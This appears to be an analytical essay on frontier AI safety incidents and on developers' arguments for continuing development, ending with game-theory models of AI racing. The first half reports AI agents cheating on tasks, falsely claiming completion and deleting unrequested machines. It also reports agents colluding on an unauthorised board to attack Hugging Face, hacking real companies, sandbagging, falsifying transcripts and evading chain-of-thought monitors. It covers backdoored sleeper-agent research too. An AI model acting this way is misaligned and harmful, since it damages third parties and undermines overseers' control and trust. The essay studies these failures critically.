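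Mythos 5 did badly partly because of a choice about its training. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task, and another without them. Staff found the second version more usable, its safety scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. A version it later trained with more of them averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The improvement in later models therefore seems to come from safety work rather than capability itself.

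Cheating on impossible programming tasks has not declined so clearly. All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 45% of the time, no better than Opus 4.6. With instructions not to cheat, its rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 37.5% for Opus 4.6. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives 37.5% without the instructions and 20% with them. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts. If the tests were that small, the difference between Opus 4.7's 45% and Mythos Preview's 37.5% is three attempts and could easily be chance.

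OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task 29% of the time, up from 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, ran the tests. OpenAI published the results in GPT-5.5's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved in one setting and got worse in another. Researchers took past conversations and had the model write the last reply. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it misrepresented what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In coding work inside OpenAI, it more often did things a reasonable user would strongly object to. One user allowed it to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and may have destroyed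 unsaved work. OpenAI says such cases remain rare and suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible. Persistence also makes a coding agent useful, so developers cannot simply remove it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills without all the safeguards it applies to its products. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

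After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

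METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for the answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer made no such check.

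The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents read about the attack and declined to take part, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then ran it when a fellow agent told it to.

The agents' training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. More training can also make a model better behaved, depending on what the training rewards. Anthropic found that Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning fell from 4.4 early in training to 1.7 near the end.

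There had been earlier signs. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were. They had the affected service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI afterwards quarantined the main model, paused some training and extended its monitoring.

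### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents were smaller, and each run involved a single agent. An outside partner had built the hacking exercises. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.
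- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realised that the system was real. When researchers re-ran it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.
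- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up. The exercise did not let it, and it eventually broke into another organisation's machine.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in its incident with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

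Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real, but assumed it had permission. In re-runs it took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on that system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and in those cases the model mostly read without changing anything. A direct instruction reduced it to zero. As with the impossible programming tasks, an explicit prohibition worked well, but somebody has to foresee the situation to write one.

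Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated six days before the first disclosure, reports that the company had assessed Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as posing "very low alignment risk". Fable 5 was not involved in the incidents, but a low rating from an audit with such gaps is weaker evidence than it appeared at the time.

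### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and models increasingly write that their situation looks like a test. OpenAI reports that Apollo found such remarks in 22.1% of its samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

Apollo also tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. In one test, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. It voiced suspicion of a test in 52% of the samples with that incentive and in none of those without it, so it may have answered honestly because it thought somebody was checking.

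A model that suspects it is in a test can also behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only after writing that something about the situation was fake. They were right, so the measured rates may exaggerate the danger. But Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way on the real internet. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Recognizing a test may therefore shift results in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

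Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, avoids some of the problem. To check the method, OpenAI used it to estimate how often GPT-5.5 had misbehaved in actual use. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, slightly larger than the 30% improvement OpenAI found in GPT-5.6. Some of that error should cancel out when both models go through the same simulation, but the improvement is less certain than the 30% figure suggests.

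### Written reasoning that reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text to spot misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had not been monitoring those tests.

Letting a monitor read a model's reasoning doesn't always help. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written so persuasively that nothing was real. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half. With the internal research model, though, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. Anthropic therefore can't solve the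 problem just by showing monitors more or less of the reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.5's in some important cases. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 often wrote that it would answer as though it had made the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote about workarounds or a plan to disclose the problem, and then presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that reads only the reasoning misses this. But GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit about files it was going to delete, and on average its reasoning was about as informative as GPT-5.5's.

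OpenAI also tests whether a model can control the form of its reasoning when asked, for example by avoiding certain words. With reasoning of about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 0.7% for GPT-5.4. Success is still rare, but a model that became good at this could hide important information from a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI now relies more heavily on such monitoring, requiring it whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests, and whenever its later Astra-class models use tools at all.

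The record of a model's actions may be unreliable. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

### What the numbers count

An incident report can show that something happens, but not how often. The rate depends on which records are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. It found six runs in which a model had attacked real systems, or one in 23,500. After discovering a seventh among records that this search had missed, it checked about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in that larger set is a rate of about one in 69 million. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs.

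None of these figures is the rate for ordinary use. Many of the 481 million records came from tasks with no hacking in them, while in the simulation an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were probably no more than a few per cent of them. But the attackers had encouraged and instructed one another, so their failures were not independent.

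Developers also control much of the evidence. OpenAI chose the dates that METR would examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment and says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks and wider access to investigate Anthropic's own incidents.

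Comparing one system card with the next is risky because the tests change. OpenAI warns that its severity categories for GPT-5.6 are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Developers also make mistakes, and Anthropic (2025) had to correct its published figures for impossible tasks in the Claude 4 card. Running one test on several models at once, as Anthropic did in September, is safer. But Anthropic wrote those scenarios after the incidents and chose ones that provoked biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models, so newer models might look better partly because nobody had searched as hard for their weaknesses.

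### Fewer failures and greater harm

Even an accurately measured fall in the failure rate would not show that models had become safer, because each failure may do more harm. Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the average harm per failure. Suppose a system fails in 2 of every 1,000 jobs and each failure costs £100, so the expected cost is £200 per 1,000 jobs. Its successor fails half as often but has access to more important systems, and each failure costs £1,000. The expected cost is now £1,000 per 1,000 jobs, five times as much. If people also give the successor three times as many jobs, the total expected cost is fifteen times as high.

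Cheating by AI models may have more serious consequences as the models become more capable. A weaker model given an impossible task might tamper with a test or falsely claim to have finished. In July 2026, agents that were also given an impossible task broke into another company, and together they did things that none could have done alone. Anthropic found no new kind of misalignment in its own incidents, but says they changed its view of how severe the consequences of the known kinds can be.

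In Anthropic's sandbox test, the rate of attempted escapes fell from 56% for Opus 4.6 to 15% for Opus 5, a factor of about 3.7. If the average attempt by Opus 5 would do more than about 3.7 times as much harm as one by Opus 4.6, the expected harm has risen. Nobody has published a measurement of that harm, so the lower rate alone does not show whether Opus 5 is safer.

Safeguards around a model can reduce how often such incidents happen and how much harm they do. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the company's three main incidents. Customers may therefore face much less risk than the incidents suggest. But developers remove some of these protections to test what a model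 can do, and the attacks on outside companies happened during such tests.

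## The reasons developers give for continuing

The companies cannot show from this record that their next models will be safe, yet they are building them. Their leaders have explained why in essays, policy papers and public posts, and most of the reasons they give concern safety or the public good. The companies also have financial reasons, but they discuss these mainly in documents for investors.

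### Capable models as research material

Anthropic has argued since its early years that people cannot make advanced AI safe without building it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting there at which the researcher Evan Hubinger planned a version of Claude that would openly try to give helpful answers and secretly try to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception, so he needed a model that could deceive someone.

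Amodei reasons similarly when he dismisses the idea of a pause in 2023. But Hubinger's work suggests that researchers could learn something from the models of the day. In January 2024 he and his colleagues reported on models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. However, the researchers had to train the bad behaviour into the models themselves, and it was most persistent in the largest ones, which supports Amodei's view that weak models make poor research subjects.

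Amodei now says that researchers can learn a great deal from models, which reverses the practical effect of his argument. If researchers already have more material than they can study, they need time more than better models. He partly accepts this, writing that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants the industry to slow down but still opposes a pause.

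A defender of continuing can reply that each generation of models fails in new ways. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised an attack, and nobody could have studied that behaviour in earlier models that lost track of a plan after a few minutes. This is true, but it will also be true of every later generation, including one whose failures nobody can contain. The argument could therefore justify any amount of progress unless a developer states in advance what it must learn from its current models before it trains the next.

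A shortage of capable models does not seem to be holding safety research back. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. One week is a small sample, and some safety research needs people more than chips. But *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026, as saying that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety".

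### If one company stopped

In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The two founded OpenAI with several others later that year. Amodei assumed much the same in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises him for stating outright that others will go ahead regardless.

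This argument is strong for a single company. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If one of them dropped out, the world would reach the same level of AI only slightly later. Even companies that favour a slowdown keep going. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

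The argument is weaker for the companies taken together. Each is right that the others will go ahead, but they do so partly because of one another. Acting on the argument has also added competitors. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and seven of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic because they wanted a company that put safety first. Amodei argues that governments should help all the companies slow down at once, since competition law may prevent them from agreeing to do so privately.

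### The argument from China

Developers also apply this reasoning to countries. In a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that democracies, not authoritarian states, must lead in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI could set millions of artificial experts to work on weapons, drones and intelligence. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent.

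President Trump also cited competition with China when he refused to slow down in September. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

Beijing did not welcome the plan either. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and had asked for tighter controls on chip exports. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, replied that fearmongering and confrontation would serve nobody's interests. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.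 Still, the two governments agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

If the United States slowed down to gain time for safety work, China would catch up once the time gained equaled the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to 12 months. For example, if the lead is nine months and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies continue as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 18 months. In that time the Americans make nine months' worth of normal progress, so they gain nine months for safety work. They would gain the same nine months if they slowed down by a different amount.

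The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would therefore use up the whole lead and probably more, unless China slowed down too. He wants to slow China by restricting its supply of chips. China is much further behind in computing power than in model quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

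The New Indian Express sees a tension in Amodei's request that the United States slow down while widening its lead. Tighter controls may gain time, but they also give Beijing a reason to treat talk of safety as a tactic. Lifland, who thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, instead wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under his plan, if China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

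Any such deal would need inspections. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Likewise, a data centre training the next AI looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions.

Moving faster might not lengthen the American lead by much. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to smuggled chips and the use of American computing power in foreign data centres. Amodei also wants measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If rivals can do this, each American advance gives them a better model to copy.

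The argument from China also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it. If nobody can control it, building it first is no advantage. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei's main complaint about China, which is that it is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state. This is a good reason to fear for people under its rule, but a government can oppress its own citizens without planning to attack other countries.

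### What delay would cost

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, and he writes that he feels the urgency personally. If he is right about the cures, any delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that AI would save 10 million lives a year. A slowdown that postponed this by one year would then mean 10 million more deaths. A disaster that killed everyone alive today would kill about 8 billion people, or 800 times as many. The slowdown would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points.

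Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Wang and Soni. For anyone who agrees with him, a year's delay would be justified if it lowered that risk by only 0.125 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reject the delay, because a risk that small can't fall by that much. The answer therefore depends less on how urgently cures are needed than on the size of the risk and whether extra time would lower it. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for caution.

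Slowing the development of frontier AI would not necessarily delay every cure by the same amount. Amodei writes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years with regulators, and he expects AI to overload them with candidates. If drugs are already queuing for approval, a few more that arrive a year late may reach patients no later than they otherwise would have. Faster approval, which he also proposes, would save lives without faster AI. Researchers could meanwhile keep using existing models for medicine, though later models might find treatments that existing ones cannot.

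Delay might also postpone economic growth. But Amodei warns that very fast growth could come with lasting unemployment and extreme inequality. He wants policy to allow more time to deal with the effects on jobs, which fits poorly with the argument that speed makes people richer.

### Releasing AI in small steps

OpenAI once strongly emphasized gradual release. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that releasing steadily better systems would let people see firsthand what AI could do and give them time to adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were low. He also thought an early start would make a sudden jump in capability less likely. If developers waited while chips kept improving, whoever resumed could immediately use all the accumulated computing power, which researchers call a compute overhang.

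Anthropic's experience supports the first part of the argument. Amodei writes that when the company drew up fixed safety requirements for future models, unimportant requirements could take up 95% of the effort, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. He thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have failed in the same way. By mid-2026, policymakers could see how frontier models had affected cybersecurity, and he found many of them more ready to act.

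But small steps help only if society can adapt to each one before the next arrives, and adapting takes more than seeing the danger. Amodei points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass one law. In June he worried that governments' first measures were at least a year behind.

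The public also sees only the systems that companies release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of an internal test. If developers use their best models privately to build better ones, customers could see products improve smoothly while the gap between those products and the company's internal models grows.

The overhang is a weaker reason than it was in 2023, because AI companies now drive much of the demand for advanced chips. If they all slowed down, manufacturers would probably make fewer chips. Altman could reply that builders would still finish the factories and data centres they had already started, so even a short pause would leave some unused capacity.

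### The race to the top

Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company that also succeeds commercially could therefore make the whole industry safer by publishing its methods and putting pressure on others to match its standards, a process he calls the "race to the top".

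His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Something similar happened in public in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like that of employees, and Altman quickly said that OpenAI would do the same.

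Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. The leading company has the most influence, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing the two, but that its record supports the strategy overall, and that it has given up revenue or part of its lead several times.

Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. This might be worth it if the best practices were good enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's further admission that a company can still set an example from second place, where it would have some of the influence without pushing the frontier forward. Amodei can reply that second place offers less influence, but he would then need to show that the extra influence from leading outweighs the extra speed.

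The practices that spread may also be weaker than they look. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, compares the outside evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. The bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection, since he now wants a law requiring evaluators.

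Amodei believes Anthropic has lowered the overall risk, but testing this would require comparing today's industry with one in which the company had never existed. Although the recruitment story shows that rivals notice good practices, it doesn't show how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because Anthropic helped to build them.

### The comparison with aircraft

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that AI will become safe through ordinary engineering. In May 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote on X that trying to work out how to control superhuman AI was like trying to make transatlantic jets safe in 1925, before the turbojet was invented. He added that jets became extremely safe through decades of careful improvement, without any magic recipe. LeCun favours a type of AI that plans its actions to meet set objectives, including guardrails. Its designers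 would still have to specify what the guardrails forbid.

Aviation did improve in this way, but its engineers learned from crashes that the rest of the world survived. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing 56 people. The authorities grounded every Comet while investigators raised wreckage from the seabed and tested another Comet in a tank of water, repeatedly changing the pressure in its cabin until the metal split. The cause was metal fatigue, and later designers allowed for it. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no way to shut it down and nobody able to investigate.

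LeCun would answer that advanced AI will not arrive in one leap. He expects developers to first build systems no smarter than animals, whose failures would be small enough to study. The attack on Hugging Face was in some ways such a failure, though it happened despite earlier warning signs. Engineers can learn about large failures from small ones only if the two have similar causes, and they cannot practice catching deception on a system too weak to deceive them.

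Amodei instead uses the aircraft comparison to argue for an American regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which would require testing by outsiders and could block a model's release. But he regards the comparison as temporary. He writes that the most powerful AI may soon look less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

### Revenue, share listings and the cost of falling behind

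Developers seldom give money as a reason to continue, though Amodei has come close to calling it a cause. Quartz notes that his January essay described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". The amounts have since become much easier to see, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives its revenue for 2023 to 2025, and News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) gives its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

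| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.58 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion |

This growth depends on new models. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors its revenue comes from customers' use of its models, and that new models drive that use. The company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent" to staying at the frontier. It released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei published his first essay on slowing down.

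The figures also give a rough idea of what a delay might cost. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic raises $81B in record IPO, eclipsing SpaceX debut* reports that at the end of October Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year, up $10 billion in one month. If growth continued at that pace and a late model held all of it back for six weeks, the annual rate would be about $15 billion lower than it would have been without the delay, or $1.25 billion a month. The true cost is probably lower, because existing models would keep attracting customers.

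Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, according to A News. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, which is most of a year's revenue at the October rate. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, and so needs new models. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that analysts at Goldman Sachs do not expect its yearly income to cover its spending until 2030.

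Anthropic could pay for a delay of some months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand before it listed, and it raised another $81.3 billion from the public offering, less the share that went to existing owners. Losing customers to a rival would be harder to repair. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone, though a month later it announced a short delay of its own.

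Investors did not obviously punish that decision. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement. According to the report, they had briefly fallen below their issue price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is a short delay. Investors might react differently to a year-long delay, particularly if OpenAI or Google used the time to take Anthropic's customers.

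Senior people also have a lot of money at stake. Business Today reports that Amodei and his six co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of shares and keep stakes worth more than $18 billion. Altman said OpenAI put off its public listing to deal with safety concerns, and Daily Sabah expects the company to try to list as early as 2027.

### What stated reasons can show about motives

Several critics think money fully explains why developers continue. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that Anthropic was promoting a slowdown it did not intend to carry out, calling this a "cost-free piece of rhetoric", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, complained that the company warns of disaster and then races ahead. Karpf is more generous, believing that Amodei means what he says, but observes that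 he "is not worried enough to delay going public".

A bad motive does not make an argument false. If Chinese companies would take the lead, they would do so whether Amodei mentioned them out of fear or greed. But even a sincere person can be too easily persuaded by arguments that suit him. This is a particular danger here because nearly all of the reasons above are reasons to keep building, which a company interested only in profit would do anyway.

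Decisions are better evidence of a company's priorities when safety and profit conflict. Giving up revenue for safety is stronger evidence than publishing an essay. Mowshowitz finds that in such cases Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes had less choice than it appeared. Altman's postponed listing would count in OpenAI's favour if safety was the real reason, but companies also postpone listings when they expect a poor price.

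The prospectus is useful evidence about incentives because a company can face lawsuits for misleading its investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. But the same fear of lawsuits encourages companies to list every conceivable danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, and investors can learn little from that count about what worries the company's leaders most.

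Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Outsiders will be able to judge that promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Even if the heads of all the leading companies were sincere about safety, a company that slowed down alone could still lose customers to the rest.

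## Mathematical models of racing and of waiting

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when competition is a good reason to keep building. Other models leave out rivals and calculate how long humanity as a whole should wait before building a superintelligence. Both give definite answers, but the answers depend heavily on numbers nobody knows.

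### Two companies and one disaster

In a simple example, two companies must each decide whether to build a dangerous new AI or wait. Made-up scores measure how good each outcome is for each company. If there is no disaster, a company that builds alone gains 30 and its rival loses 10. If both build without a disaster, they share the market and gain 10 each. If both wait, each gets 0. If either builds, a disaster can happen, and each company then loses 100.

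With a 20% chance of disaster, going ahead alone is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4. The other values follow in the same way.

| What happens | Value to this company at 20% risk | Value to this company at 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| It goes ahead, the rival waits | 4 | −22 |
| Both go ahead | −12 | −34 |
| It waits, the rival goes ahead | −28 | −46 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |

At 20%, each company does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 0 if its rival waits, and −12 instead of −28 if its rival goes ahead. So both go ahead and get −12, although both would have got 0 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two suspects each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both have done better if neither had confessed. Trust does not solve the problem, because even a company that is certain its rival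 will wait prefers to go ahead, so the two need an agreement that somebody can enforce.

At a 40% risk of disaster, a company that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because going ahead alone is worth −22. But if it expects its rival to go ahead, it will do the same, since −34 is better than −46. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who settle for hares if they doubt each other. At 40% risk, a company should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 35% likely to wait. At 25% risk, it would have to be about 86% sure. Greater danger therefore makes it easier for the companies to hold back, provided they both see the danger.

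Companies may disagree about the risk, and a single confident company can then start a race that all the others would have preferred to avoid. If one company puts the risk at 10%, it values going ahead alone at 17 and will go ahead whatever its rival does. Even if the rival puts the risk at 40%, it will go ahead too once it realises this.

With these payoffs, both companies gain from racing when the risk is below about 9%. They face a prisoner's dilemma from there up to about 23%, and a stag hunt above that. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches the same pattern from a similar game. If winning is worth W and a disaster costs D, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster is above

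W/(W + D).

In the example, this is 30/130, or 23%. It falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the post points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so the hard part is verifying that the other side complies.

The post also notes, correctly, that the formula does not include the harm from losing the race, so a fear of losing to China cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear does increase how much a company must trust its rival before it waits. At a 40% risk of disaster, a company that would lose 10 by waiting while its rival won must be about 35% sure that its rival will wait too. If it would lose 50, it must be about 62% sure.

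### Conitzer's flammable house

Conitzer analysed a simpler game in November 2026, after people at the FAR.AI event disagreed about whether the race to recursive self-improvement is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to start the process. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1 and gets no benefit from the other player's process. Each process does expected damage r to each player.

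He first assumes that the damage adds up, so two processes are twice as dangerous as one. A player then gets 1 − r by starting alone, 1 − 2r if both start, and −r if only the other starts.

| Value of r | Starts alone | Both start | Only the other starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −3/2 | Neither has a reason to start |

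In this version, the players face a prisoner's dilemma whenever r is between 1/2 and 1. Most people at the event thought the danger was much greater than that. If they are right, starting is a mistake even for a purely selfish player, so the usual excuse about rivals does not hold.

Conitzer then makes the opposite assumption, that recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no danger. With r at 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2 whether or not the other does, while a player who waits gets −3/2 if the other starts and 0 if neither does, which makes the game a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks this version is closer to the argument that developers may as well continue because the danger will be there anyway. He expects the truth to lie between his two assumptions.

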